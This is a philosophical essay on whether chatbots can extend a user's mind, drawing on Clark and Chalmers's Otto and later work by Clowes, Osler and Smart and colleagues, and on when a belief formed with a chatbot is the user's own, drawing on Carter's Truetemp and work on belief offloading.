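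Whether endorsement is automatic depends on the user. Nadia probably accepts her own notes without thinking, while a careful baker would check the egg carton. In the open problem, automatic endorsement would defeat the purpose, because Nadia would be receiving conclusions about the second shop instead of reasoning about it.

Newly generated text fails the past-endorsement condition most clearly. Otto's notebook contains the address because he once accepted that the museum was there. The answer about the egg did not exist until Nadia asked for it, so she could not have endorsed it earlier. She may accept it as soon as she reads it, but her acceptance did not cause the text to be written, as Otto's did. Even if she had once known the answer and forgotten it, the model could have written the same sentence if she had never accepted it.

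Some of Nadia's stored notes may not meet the condition either. If she remarked that she might stop baking rye bread in the spring, the software might record this as a plan, which is close to what she endorsed but not the same. But generated text can meet the condition later. If Nadia checks the answer about the egg, accepts it and saves it, the answer then has the same kind of history as the address in Otto's notebook.

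### Dropping the past-endorsement condition

Clark and Chalmers recognised that people may have beliefs they never consciously endorsed, such as a belief about the colour of a neighbour's door. Requiring past endorsement for beliefs stored in a notebook but not for those stored in a brain would go against the parity principle.

Without the condition, however, a trusted and constantly used chatbot would give its user an enormous number of beliefs. Suppose Nadia consults hers about everything and never doubts it. Before she asks about the egg, the answer is easily available, she would accept it, and it would guide her actions. By the remaining three conditions, she seems to believe it already, along with the answers to millions of questions she will never ask. Clark and Chalmers raise a smaller version of this puzzle when they ask whether someone believes the contents of a page before reading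 it.

People do have beliefs they have never considered, for instance that no giraffe has been prime minister of Canada. But these follow easily from other things they accept. Nadia can't infer how long the egg keeps from anything she accepts, except perhaps that the chatbot is usually right.

The answers also vary. If one wording of the question produces "two days" and another "four days", the three conditions do not determine which she believed before she asked. And if the company replaced the model, thousands of her supposed beliefs could change overnight. A defender could count only answers that stay the same however she asks. That would remove the contradictions, but she would still have a vast number of beliefs about things she has never thought of.

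A weaker condition avoids most of this by requiring only that the information entered the store through the person's own perception, learning or thought, whether or not she consciously endorsed it. The neighbour's door, Otto's address and the notes Nadia wrote all meet this condition. Beliefs that someone implanted by tampering with a person's memory would not, which some people may find too strict. A chatbot's newly generated answers also fail to meet it. On either version of the condition, a chatbot's saved notes could hold some of a user's beliefs, while its new answers could only cause her to form beliefs.

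### From Otto's notebook to LLM-Otto

Otto decides what goes into his notebook, but users of online services have less control. In *The Internet Extended Person*, Clowes (2020) imagines Cloud-Otto, who keeps his information on a smartphone connected to an online store. One of his apps, WeGo, holds a list of his ten favourite places in New York. It gives him audio directions to each in turn, so if he visits the Museum of Modern Art today, the museum moves to the bottom of the list.

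The company then upgrades the service and emails Cloud-Otto the new terms, but he is busy and does not read them properly. Because he neither pays nor opts out, WeGo now selects whichever attraction visitors rated highest in the past week. So far this has always been the Empire State Building, and he keeps going there without realising that the app has stopped using his list.

Clowes argues that WeGo still meets the trust-and-glue conditions, and even Kim Sterelny's stricter requirements that a resource be adapted to its user and entrenched in the user's habits. But he finds it very odd to count the app as part of Otto when Otto cannot control it or even notice that it no longer serves his purposes.

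Clowes is right that the upgrade doesn't affect constant use, easy access or automatic endorsement. But it does affect past endorsement, the condition that Clark and Chalmers were readiest to give up, because the app now chooses Otto's destination based on strangers' high ratings, without using his own earlier choices. This condition also suggests that information someone else puts in Otto's notebook is not yet his belief, even if he acts on it, which would answer the question about tampering that Clark and Chalmers left open.

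Clowes himself attributes the problem to the app's lack of reflective transparency. Reflective transparency is how far a system lets its user see and control how it produces its results. WeGo is so easy to use that nothing prompts Cloud-Otto to think about how it works. Clowes uses "exoself" for an outside system that helps make someone who they are, and "doppelganger" for one that only appears to do this while undermining the person's agency. He allows that someone could still count the altered app as part of Otto's mind, but then it becomes hard to see Otto as a coherent agent.

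People cannot inspect how their own memories work either, and Clowes acknowledges that this is a problem for his proposal. He replies that transparency is a matter of degree, and that people who stay alert to how an opaque system prompts them can develop an intuitive sense of how it works. This is a good answer for a system that behaves consistently, but less so for one that a company may alter just after the user has learned what to expect.

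*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) replaces the app with a chatbot. LLM-Otto relies on a chatbot that records their past conversations, and he asks it to remind him of his favourite places. The chatbot is easy to reach and tailors its answers to him. He trusts it, and it lets him remember what he could not remember alone. If the provider put the conversation history behind a paywall, the chatbot might answer the same question with generic New York attractions, and LLM-Otto could mistake these for his own favourites.

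LLM-Otto's memory can also go wrong when the provider changes nothing. In Osler's example, the chatbot lists an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among LLM-Otto's favourites, and he searches Manhattan for it. If the chatbot also showed him a generated picture of himself there, he might come to remember a visit he never made. Twin Otto's notebook contained a mistake too, but Twin Otto wrote it himself. LLM-Otto's list mixes places he once endorsed with one that doesn't exist, and he cannot tell from the text which is which.

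Osler holds that Otto's false memory is distributed across Otto and the chatbot, just as his accurate memories are. This is a claim about distributed cognition, which Osler treats as a matter of degree. Osler takes no position on whether the most tightly integrated cases are extended minds. The joint process could therefore go wrong even if the chatbot is not part of Otto's mind.

### Coupling, spread and scaffolding

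Some philosophers deny that even the original notebook is part of Otto's mind. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse defenders of the thesis of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that something is part of a cognitive process because it interacts closely with one. In their analogy, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and the bending controls the air conditioning, but the bending does not extend into the room.

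Clark and Chalmers invite this charge when they point out that removing the outside part of a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. Cutting off a person's oxygen would also lower her competence, but oxygen is not part of her thinking.

Clark replies that coupling brings an object into a larger system, and that the object's role in that system is what matters. The object does not become cognitive on its own, just as a single neuron does not think on its own. The argument therefore still depends on whether the notebook's role is enough like that of memory. Adams and Aizawa think it is not, partly because they hold that cognitive states have meaning of their own, while marks on paper have meaning only by convention.

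A chatbot's text has the same problem as Otto's handwriting. Critics can also doubt that a notebook does any cognitive work, because it does no processing. Chatbots raise a further question, because a functionalist might readily agree that a chatbot does cognitive work but still doubt that the work belongs to its user.

Critics also worry that this view extends the mind too far. If a notebook can be part of the mind, perhaps a library or an accountant can be too. Clark and Chalmers use their conditions to set a limit, though they accept some surprising cases. They suggest that a waiter at a customer's favourite restaurant might hold the customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and they cite the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife supplied the names he forgot.

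This limit is harder to maintain for a chatbot than for a waiter, because people can consult a chatbot on almost any subject. One language model could also become part of millions of minds at once. Sterelny's requirement that a resource be adapted to its user would exclude the shared model, but perhaps not the notes the software keeps about one person.

Sterelny and Robert Rupert agree that people depend heavily on outside resources, but they think scaffolding explains this well enough. Rupert argues that the embedded view accounts for the same findings with less change to psychology, since psychologists can go on studying one lasting organism that uses different tools at different times. Sterelny compares this dependence to cooking, which people rely on and which has shaped human teeth and guts, without making a saucepan part of the digestive system.

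Defenders can reply, as Clark does to the "Otto 2-step", that mentioning the notebook as a separate tool explains nothing extra. Explanations of what Otto does can leave the notebook out because it stays the same. This reply works less well for a chatbot's new answers. If Nadia throws the egg away after three days, adding that she asked her chatbot helps explain why, because she might have got a different answer if she had worded the question differently or asked on another day. Her saved notes may be more like Otto's notebook, provided the software returns them unchanged.

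### Digital Andy and who starts the search

Clark has since helped study whether an AI system could itself have an extended mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, about 980,000 words, into short passages. When a user asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to a GPT model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the model. The passages serve as an external memory, somewhat like Otto's notebook.

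The researchers tested the system on 20 questions. Without the passages, and with only a general instruction to be helpful, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. It identified him correctly when given the passages, but also when it had no passages and was told to impersonate Clark. The model had apparently learned some of Clark's philosophy in training, so the outside memory was partly redundant.

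Smart and colleagues think an outside resource can extend a person's mind even when she could have managed without it. If Inga chose to look up the museum's address in a notebook, the notebook would guide her even though she could have remembered it. Similarly, someone who can multiply 777 by 999 mentally may still use paper. Extension depends on whether the system actually uses the outside information. By the same reasoning, a person who could have answered a question unaided may still extend her thinking by using a chatbot.

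They find a more serious problem in how the search begins. Otto opens his notebook himself because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the program receives the question, searches the passages, calls the model and displays the reply, while the model never starts a search. It would make as much sense to call the model part of the program's extended system as to call the program part of the model's. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system. But according to a footnote, this argument comes from Smart, the lead author, and the authors disagree about its importance, so it is not clear that Clark shares the verdict. The paper does quote an earlier passage in which Clark says that a neural network's searches of outside storage can be parts of extended computational processes.

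Newer systems, in which the model decides when to search, largely avoid the problem, but they make it harder to defend the claim that a chatbot is part of a human user's mind. Although Nadia starts the exchange about the egg, as Otto does when he opens his notebook, she does not decide which notes the software retrieves or whether the model searches the web. If the chatbot sends her a reminder she has not asked for, she does not start the exchange either.

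### Systems that do too much of the work

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019 that some AI systems are "AI extenders", coupled so tightly with a person's thinking that removing them would take away the abilities they provide. Osler reports that their examples include systems that tag and sort a person's experiences to help her remember them, and systems that pick up what a listener missed. The removal test does not answer Adams and Aizawa's objection, because people also lose abilities when they lose their scaffolding. The idea is more useful for distinguishing AI systems that people think with from systems that do the thinking for them.

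According to Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Vold holds that the more independently a system operates, the less sense it makes to regard it as an extension of someone's mind. Chalmers similarly suggested in a talk that ChatGPT might work too independently to extend the mind of a user who has it write a text.

Nyholm illustrates the problem with the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. A human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Nyholm asks us to suppose that this man had only a vague idea of how to play. If AlphaGo had extended his mind, he would have been one of the best Go players in the world during the match, which is hard to believe.

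Independence cannot be the whole explanation, because much of what the brain does also happens without a person's direction. Nobody decides how to retrieve a name from memory. But a person can often tell that a name sounds wrong and try again, and what she remembers can correct what she thought she saw. The man at the Go board, as Nyholm describes him, could not have recognised a bad move. His lack of cognitive integration with AlphaGo seems a better reason to deny that it extended his mind. By this standard, the chatbot comes closer to being part of Nadia's mind in her evening of reasoning than with the egg, because she knows her business well enough to object to a bad argument about it.

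*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) argues that the trust-and-glue conditions assume the resource is passive. If only the person generates anything, effortless use is a sign that the tool is carrying out her intentions. But a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements can feel just as effortless while it partly controls the stroke.

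"Midtended cognition" is a proposed term for something between intention and extension. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional creation of something, and the person keeps some sense of authorship over the result. For example, a speaker trying to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing cannot find the right word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as the word he wanted. Software that completes a programmer's code as she types can contribute in the same way.

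Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify such cases by width and depth. Width is how much of the person's context and past work the system draws on, and depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions are mixed. When the two exchange complete sentences, paragraphs or pictures, they are having a conversation. Midtended cognition requires the system to contribute at a finer scale, for example by supplying words within a sentence. Most exchanges with ChatGPT therefore count as conversations, including Nadia's evening of reasoning, however much it changes her mind.

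Their definition leaves a problem about authorship. They acknowledge that people may accept a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. The speaker who accepts "abstruse" already had the opinion and lacked only the word. Someone who accepts a whole paragraph out of laziness may feel just as much like its author, but has far less reason to.

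### Consulting a chatbot and conversing with one

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". On their account, a resource extends the mind only if its user automatically endorses what it delivers. People should not automatically endorse a language model's output, because language models make mistakes and tend to express too much confidence. Margondai and colleagues prefer to speak of AI extenders, which they say do not require automatic endorsement. The term also suits their concern that an adaptive system can weaken people's skills, make them dependent or manipulate them.

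This argument leaves open what happens when people use a chatbot badly. Someone who accepts everything it produces meets the condition that a careful user fails, and so has a better claim to an extended mind. This is odd but not contradictory, because the trust-and-glue conditions concern how information functions in a person's life, and Otto's notebook would function the same way if it were full of errors. A chatbot could therefore be part of someone's mind even if she was unwise to rely on it.

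The argument is also stronger for some uses than for others. If Nadia has found over several months that the software returns her notes unchanged, she can reasonably accept the one about the mill without checking it. She has less reason to accept an answer about food safety unchecked, because she may not know how reliable the model is on that subject. If models were more reliable, automatic endorsement would be sensible for more questions, but the answers would still fail the past-endorsement condition.

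*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) argues that using a chatbot is usually closer to social interaction than to ordinary tool use. It takes an enactive approach, which explains thinking through the activity of living beings that maintain themselves and have something at stake in what happens to them. When two people talk, each brings their own needs and standards, and the conversation can develop in ways that neither controls. The paper calls this participatory sense-making. A language model cannot take part in it, because it depends on people to exist and keep running and has no standards of its own. Yet users respond to it much as they would to a conversation partner. The paper calls this one-sided activity, in which only the human makes sense of what is said, "susceptive sense-making".

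When Cuffari and colleagues say that chatbots lack autonomy, they mean that nothing matters to the system itself. Vold uses the word for how much a system does without human input, and holds that some AI systems are too autonomous in this sense to extend a mind. The two claims are compatible, because a chatbot could do most of the work on a problem and still have no stake in the answer. The enactive account thus explains why a chatbot is not a full partner in a conversation, but it does not show that a chatbot cannot be part of a mind, since Otto's notebook has no stake in anything either.

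Cuffari and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people incorporate chatbots. In instrumental incorporation, a person comes to rely on what the chatbot makes possible, as a blind person relies on a cane. A researcher might plan her day assuming the chatbot can summarize twenty articles in under ten minutes. In linguistic incorporation, the chatbot's ways of using language become the person's own, so that she uses the word "delve", for example, more often than she did before ChatGPT. The paper cites research on YouTube videos and recorded talks which suggests that words like this have entered people's speech.

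Instrumental incorporation resembles what defenders of the extended mind describe, and the user loses the ability it provides if the service closes. Linguistic incorporation does not require an extended mind. Once a user has picked up a chatbot's phrases, and perhaps its ways of arguing, she can use them with her own brain, and they will keep affecting her thinking even if she never uses the chatbot again. Deciding where her mind ends would not settle whether the opinions she forms in this way are her own.

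## When a belief worked out with a chatbot is the user's own

Suppose Ruth has no firm view on climate policy. She talks to a chatbot about it and comes to believe that her country should tax carbon dioxide emissions. This is a co-authored belief, meaning that a user and a chatbot jointly worked out its content or the reasons for it. The belief is Ruth's in the sense that she holds it, but it is harder to say whether she governed her own thinking in reaching it.

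Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, distinguish having a belief of one's own from being autonomous. They call a belief robust if it tends to survive new experience, information and reflection, and fragile if it does not. They describe a mother who is equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. News about football could easily change her mind about the Swans, but almost nothing would change her mind about her son, because wishful thinking sustains that belief. The belief about her son is characteristic of her, so in their sense it is her own. They say the same of beliefs that are stable because of brainwashing. Autonomy also requires that a person's values respond to the reasons she has.

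Ruth's opinion could therefore become her own, in this psychological sense, simply by lasting. Autonomy calls for a more demanding test, and the philosophical literature suggests at least four:

- Abilities: the belief came from Ruth's own cognitive abilities, such as her reasoning and memory.
- Endorsement: she accepts the belief on reflection, or would accept it if she knew how she came to have it.
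- Answerability: she can answer for the belief by giving reasons that she regards as her own.
- History: the belief's history contains no bypass, which means causing someone to hold a belief without the exercise of their own cognitive abilities.

The endorsement test comes from work on desires. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act and has no deeper objection to wanting this. Sayre-McCord and Smith point out that the idea does not apply neatly to beliefs, because wanting to have a belief sounds like wishful thinking. For beliefs, it makes more sense to ask whether Ruth still thinks hers is well supported after reflecting on it.

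Osborne offers a version of the answerability test in *Doxastic Responsibility, Guidance Control, and Ownership of Belief*. Under it, a person owns a belief if she holds it for reasons she takes herself to have and it reflects a judgement she is disposed to endorse. It always makes sense to ask people for their reasons for a belief, but not for a muscle spasm. Beliefs implanted by hypnosis will probably fail the test because they have no connection with the person's judgements and values.

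Osborne imagines Jane, whose brain disease gradually destroys her beliefs. Without her knowledge, her brother's computer program copies them each morning and replaces any that she loses overnight. Eventually all her beliefs are copies, but she still endorses them and they still reflect her judgements, so Osborne thinks other people can properly ask her to justify them. According to *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, Breyer and Greco (2008) have a stricter account, which requires that a belief come from a mechanism for which the person has taken responsibility. Jane has not done so, because she does not know about the program. But it is hard to see whose beliefs they would be if not hers. Apparently, a person's belief can still be their own when a machine helps to preserve it.

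### Truetemp and the implanted reasons

Carter's defence of the history test starts from a thought experiment that Keith Lehrer published in 1990. A surgeon implants an accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Truetemp, who has no idea it is there. The device makes him think of the current temperature and accept the thought without checking it. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees. Most philosophers judge that he does not know this, even though the device is reliable.

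Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, goes through the usual explanations of this verdict and argues that a better device would defeat each of them:

1. Lehrer and William Alston think that Truetemp lacks a further belief that would justify him. For Lehrer, it is the belief that his temperature thoughts come from a reliable process. For Alston, it is any belief that could serve as a good reason.
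2. Carter imagines a deluxe device that implants the missing belief as well and makes Truetemp base his temperature belief on it. He still does not know the temperature, because the device compelled him to accept the reason in just the same way.
3. John Greco and Duncan Pritchard think that knowledge must come from a cognitive ability, and that an ability must be integrated with the rest of a person's thinking. Truetemp's temperature beliefs respond to nothing else he believes.
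4. Carter imagines a still more advanced device that rewires Truetemp's brain until the process is integrated. Truetemp now has an ability, but the device compels him to use it, so he still seems not to know.
5. Carter concludes that no condition about a belief's connection to the truth can explain the verdict, because some device could satisfy it while bypassing the person. Knowledge must therefore also require autonomous belief.

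The last step generalises from a few cases and depends on Carter's judgement about the most advanced device. Someone who thinks a fully rewired Truetemp does know the temperature can stop at the fourth step.

Carter then considers what could make a belief autonomous, such as prior consent. Consent can make people responsible for what happens to their minds without giving them knowledge. A driver who chose to take hallucinogenic drugs is responsible for the crash that follows, unlike a driver who was drugged by force. But Truetemp would be no closer to knowing the temperature if he had paid a scientist to experiment on him.

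Carter argues that a person's present state of mind does not settle the matter either, using the example of Ann and Beth, who have identical beliefs about Cicero's scribe although Beth has been brainwashed. John Christman proposes asking how someone would react to an accurate account of where an attitude came from. He describes a woman who has rejected many of the traits she owes to a childhood abuser. She still loves playing the piano, but has forgotten that the abuser taught her. Because she would feel alienated from her playing if she remembered, Christman does not count her as autonomous in this respect.

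Carter thinks the proposal fails for knowledge, whatever its merits for piano playing. Suppose Truetemp learned yesterday's temperature from an expert meteorologist, but dislikes meteorologists because one treated him badly when he was a child. Learning the source would alienate him from a good belief. Or suppose he is enthusiastic about merging people with machines. He would be delighted to hear about the implant, but he still would not know the temperature. These cases count against the endorsement test in general, since people can disown sound beliefs and welcome implanted ones.

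Carter adapts his own account from Alfred Mele's work on moral responsibility. A belief fails to be autonomous if it meets both of these conditions:

- The person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences.
- As a result, she cannot easily enough give it up.

The odd wording deals with particular problems. "Pre-empted" covers a device that surgeons implant in infancy, before the child has any abilities to bypass. A competence, in the sense Carter takes from Ernest Sosa, is an ability to reach the truth when one is in a fit state and suitable surroundings. Carter needs this notion because Truetemp might be very drunk when he agrees in advance to each belief the surgeons offer him, or he might be sober but have no information and decide by flipping a coin. In both cases he would be using his mind, but not in a way that makes the beliefs his. "Easily enough" excludes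 freak events, such as a bolt of lightning that erases the belief.

Because a belief must meet both conditions to be non-autonomous, one that was acquired badly can still become the person's own. Carter describes a version of Truetemp who can easily drop his temperature belief. This Truetemp examines the belief freely, discovers that the device is reliable and decides to keep the belief. Carter sees no clear reason to deny that he knows the temperature.

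### Is autonomy a separate requirement?

In *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, Sylvan replies that Carter's condition already follows from existing accounts of knowledge. On Sosa's view, people know something only if their belief is accurate because they exercised a competence, so a belief that bypassed their competences is not knowledge. Sylvan thinks it would be incoherent to describe a device that compels someone to meet this requirement, just as it would be to describe one that compels someone to meet Carter's own autonomy condition. Sylvan gives the same reply for theories that explain justification as the competent use of reasons.

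Sylvan also doubts what Carter says about Beth. If the scientists gave her a mind exactly like Ann's, she has Ann's rational capacities and uses them in holding her belief. She may therefore know who Cicero's scribe was, even though she came to know it strangely. Similarly, a North Korean viewer who trusts state television out of patriotism can still learn the local weather from it. On the Kantian view Sylvan prefers, people hold a belief autonomously if they process their evidence rationally for as long as they hold it.

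Chris Tweedt, reviewing Carter's 2022 book on the subject for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that the most advanced device may have become part of Truetemp, just as someone with an artificial heart still counts as pumping blood. Tweedt also thinks consent might matter more than Carter allows. A student who enrols in a class with a professor she considers reliable can gain knowledge by passively accepting what the professor tells her, and someone who agrees to an implant may be in a similar position. Even if knowledge requires autonomy, this could be because justification or belief requires it.

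Tweedt's strongest objection is to Carter's condition about how easily a belief can be given up. The device could make Truetemp drop a temperature belief whenever he met strong evidence against it. His beliefs would then be easy to give up, so Carter's definition would count them as autonomous, although Carter denies that they are. Tweedt advises Carter to remove the condition. A smaller change would be to require that people can give the belief up through their own competences. This would exclude the device's help but keep the case of the man who examines his belief freely.

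Pritchard agrees with Sylvan that ability-based accounts can already exclude beliefs engineered into a person, once we properly understand what it takes for a tool to extend someone's knowledge. *The self saves the day!* (Graham, 2024) also expresses doubt that Carter has established an autonomy condition on knowledge, but grants the condition for the sake of argument and criticises his account of what makes knowledge valuable.

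This dispute is mainly about whether knowledge requires autonomy as a separate condition, and less about whether Truetemp's original belief is defective. If Sylvan is right, the abilities test and the history test nearly coincide, because a belief that comes from a person's competences cannot have bypassed them. For chatbot users, it matters more that several of these views allow a belief with a poor origin to become autonomous later. Carter's example is the man who freely examines his belief, and Sylvan accepts it. Pritchard adds that a belief acquired without autonomy becomes autonomous once the person has integrated it with the rest of her thinking.

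### How a chatbot user differs from Truetemp

Truetemp never asks about the temperature, does not know he has a source, and cannot help accepting its output. Ruth, by contrast, knows she is using a chatbot. She chooses the question, reads the answer, and can argue with it, check it elsewhere or close the window. She believes the text on her screen only if she understands it and judges it right. Her competences therefore play some part in almost any belief she forms this way, so Carter's definition would rarely count such a belief as compelled.

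But Schwengerer, in *Partially Autonomous Belief*, argues that bypass comes in degrees. The evidence concerns processing fluency, the speed and ease with which people take in information. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people saw statements such as "Lima is in Peru" in different colours on a white background. They more often judged a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. In another experiment, people rated unfamiliar sayings as more accurate when they rhymed, as with "Woes unite foes" compared with "Woes unite enemies". Colour and rhyme have nothing to do with truth, so to the extent that they affect a belief, the belief did not come from the person's competences.

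Schwengerer illustrates the difference this can make with Tom and Ella, who both want to know why jobs are scarce. Some politicians blame an intricate conspiracy, while others blame a recession and repeat the slogan "Recession in session" everywhere. The recession explanation feels obviously right to Tom because it is easy to follow. He considers the arguments, but they would not have convinced him by themselves. The explanation feels obviously right to Ella too, but she is an economist, and the arguments alone would have convinced her. Schwengerer holds that only Ella knows the recession is to blame, and proposes adding to Carter's definition that a person's competences must be able to produce the belief on their own.

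This fits chatbots better than Truetemp does, because a chatbot can present a weak argument in prose as clear as it would use for a strong one. But the experiments tested only quick judgements about single sentences, and Schwengerer has to stipulate an unusual psychology for Tom, in which ease of reading leaves him with a political belief he can hardly give up. Most people who accept a well-written answer could probably still change their minds.

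### Belief offloading and ordinary testimony

Belief offloading means letting an outside system do the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, say that an interaction with an AI system counts as belief offloading if it meets three conditions:

1. Dependence: the user adopts the belief at least partly because of how the system framed, synthesised or recommended it.
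2. Commitment: she goes on to reason from the belief or act on it.
3. Sustained conformity: her later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the system originally produced.

They first say that offloading requires all the conditions, but later allow that it may already have occurred when only dependence and commitment are present. On the later account, offloading becomes stable when conformity is sustained.

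Guingrich and colleagues' main example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a language model where to buy groceries. The model suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. She starts shopping there regularly, and over time she and others come to see her as aligned with a posh group. Had she considered her own values, she might have chosen the cheaper ALDI, where most of her friends shop. In a contrasting case, a user asks for a nearby shop with good prices and products. The model replies that Waitrose is closest and has a better reputation for quality, but costs more than an ALDI slightly farther away, and the user picks ALDI. Guingrich and colleagues regard this as mere cognitive offloading, because the user left the search to the model but made the decision herself.

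The three conditions do not explain this contrast. The second shopper also believes that ALDI is cheaper because the model told her so. She acts on that belief and may shop there for years. Unlike the first shopper, she compared the options in light of what she cares about. Guingrich and colleagues come closer to this difference when they separate offloading from delegation. In delegation, a person might have a system gather arguments about a policy but keeps the final say over what to believe.

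Ordinary testimony is harder to distinguish from belief offloading. Guingrich and colleagues claim that the dependence condition separates the two. They suggest that a human speaker passes on a belief, whereas an AI system generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have managed alone. But a doctor who combines symptoms and test results into a diagnosis also generates a claim the patient would not have reached alone, and a friend could have recommended Waitrose with the same effect. A chatbot that repeats a date from an encyclopedia does little more than pass it on. Guingrich and colleagues also define belief offloading to include reliance on other "agents, or institutions", so some testimony seems to be a form of offloading.

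A chatbot differs from a friend, who usually believes what she recommends and can be held to account for it. Millions of people also consult the same few models, so similar advice could make their opinions more alike, which is one of the main risks raised in the paper. These differences matter for responsibility and public debate, but they do not show that a belief someone gets from a chatbot is any less her own than one she gets from a friend on equally good grounds.

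On Sayre-McCord and Smith's account, a belief that lasts and guides a person in many situations is robust, so it is characteristic of her and therefore her own. Oddly, offloading produces such beliefs if it continues for long enough. Through sustained conformity, the newcomer may become a committed Waitrose customer, and her friends would describe her as one, even though she never had a reason of her own to shop there.

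### Does an extended mind settle ownership?

If a chatbot were part of its user's mind, the problem of ownership might seem to disappear. The argument would run as follows:

1. If a chatbot is part of a user's mind, then its processing is part of her thinking.
2. The conclusions of a person's own thinking are her own.
3. Therefore, if a chatbot is part of a user's mind, the conclusions it produces are her own.

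If meeting the trust-and-glue conditions were enough to make a belief the user's own, ownership would be surprisingly easy to get. One of those conditions is automatic endorsement, so a user would have a stronger claim to own a chatbot's conclusions if she stopped checking them.

The second premise is false even of thinking entirely in the head. Truetemp's device is inside his skull, and what the scientists made Beth believe is stored only in her brain, yet Carter denies that either of them believes autonomously. Sayre-McCord and Smith make a similar point about addiction. A stable craving for a drug may be an important part of who someone is, even if she sincerely wants to be rid of it, but it persists because she cannot adjust it in response to reasons. Since a compulsion in the head is not autonomous, the parity principle gives no grounds for treating one more favourably when it runs through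 a chatbot.

Tweedt's comparison with the artificial heart does not save the argument, because it suggests at most that a device can be part of a person. A heart can pump blood without the person approving of her heartbeat or explaining it to others, so the comparison leaves open whether she owns the conclusions that a device produces.

A defender could restrict the second premise to thinking whose parts can correct one another. This is more plausible, because a person whose other knowledge can overrule the chatbot has some control over what she ends up believing. But then the belief would be her own because of cognitive integration, not because the chatbot was part of her mind, and she could have a good deal of integration with a chatbot that was merely a tool. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues likewise hold, in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, that AI systems which extend people's thinking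 can broaden their abilities as moral agents, but can also undermine their autonomy and reduce their responsibility. We therefore can't tell which of these effects a system has just from knowing that it extends someone's mind.

Ownership also does not require the chatbot to be part of the user's mind. The logic student Dana worked through De Morgan's rule with her professor's help and saw why it holds. The belief is hers because she used her own reasoning, accepts the rule on reflection, and can explain it, even though her professor was not part of her mind. A chatbot could have taught her the rule with the same result, serving only as scaffolding for her reasoning.

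People can also be responsible for claims they did little to produce. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource work to AI enhancements are no less responsible for mistakes in the research they report, although the group that designed the enhancement may sometimes share the responsibility. A researcher may therefore have a duty to answer for a result she cannot explain. Having that duty does not make her able to answer, which is what the answerability test requires.

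### Four ways to favour a carbon tax

A carbon tax charges emitters for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release. Supporters argue that it lets firms and households find the cheapest ways to cut emissions. Critics object that it can fall hardest on poorer households, which tend to spend more of their income on energy, and supporters reply that the government could return the money as equal payments to everyone. Ruth might have come to favour the tax in any of these ways:

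- Weighing both sides: she asks the chatbot for the best arguments on each side, questions the ones that seem weak, checks two of the factual claims elsewhere and makes up her mind.
- Adopting a summary: she asks whether a carbon tax is a good idea, reads half a page of clear reasons in favour and agrees.
- Having a hunch elaborated: she already suspects that polluters should pay. She returns to the subject over several weeks, and the chatbot helps her to turn the suspicion into a detailed case.
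- Trusting in advance: she has decided to accept the chatbot's view on questions of policy. She asks about the carbon tax, and the answer is that she should support it.

| Route | Abilities | Endorsement | Answerability | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing both sides | Met, if the arguments were a fair selection | Met | Met, including for common objections | No bypass |
| Adopting a summary | Partly met, since she understood the reasons but hardly tested them | Probably met | Met for the reasons she read, but not for new objections | Partial bypass if the clear writing tipped the balance |
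| Having a hunch elaborated | Met for the hunch, uncertain for her present confidence | Strongly met | Seems met, though the reasons may not be why she believes it | No bypass at the start, uncertain afterwards |
| Trusting in advance | Met only if she chose her source competently | Met while she stands by her decision | Met only by pointing to the chatbot | No compulsion, but her consent does not make up for a careless choice |

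Ruth would probably endorse her belief in all four cases, so the endorsement test hardly distinguishes them. The history test does not clearly exclude any of them, because nothing compelled her. That test works well for implants and brainwashing, but it is too coarse for most conversations. The other two tests are more informative. Ruth can pass either to a greater or lesser extent, which fits the graded view of autonomy that Bracker and van Woudenberg defend.

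Even when Ruth weighs both sides, the chatbot influences her conclusion by supplying the arguments. If it left out the effect on poorer households, she would be reasoning well about an incomplete set of arguments. Competent reasoning depends on suitable surroundings as well as clear thinking, so her outside checks are part of what makes the belief hers. Two checks might not reveal an omission, however, since people tend to check the claims in front of them.

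The summary gives Ruth reasons that she sincerely regards as her own, which is enough to meet Osborne's condition for owning a belief. But if a colleague asks how the tax would affect a family that already struggles to heat its home, and the half page did not cover this, she may have no answer until she asks the chatbot again. Whether she resembles Tom or Ella depends on whether the same reasons would have persuaded her in clumsier prose, which is hard for her to judge. If she later looks for the main objections, thinks about them and keeps her view, the belief becomes hers in much the same way as Truetemp's belief becomes his when he examines it freely.

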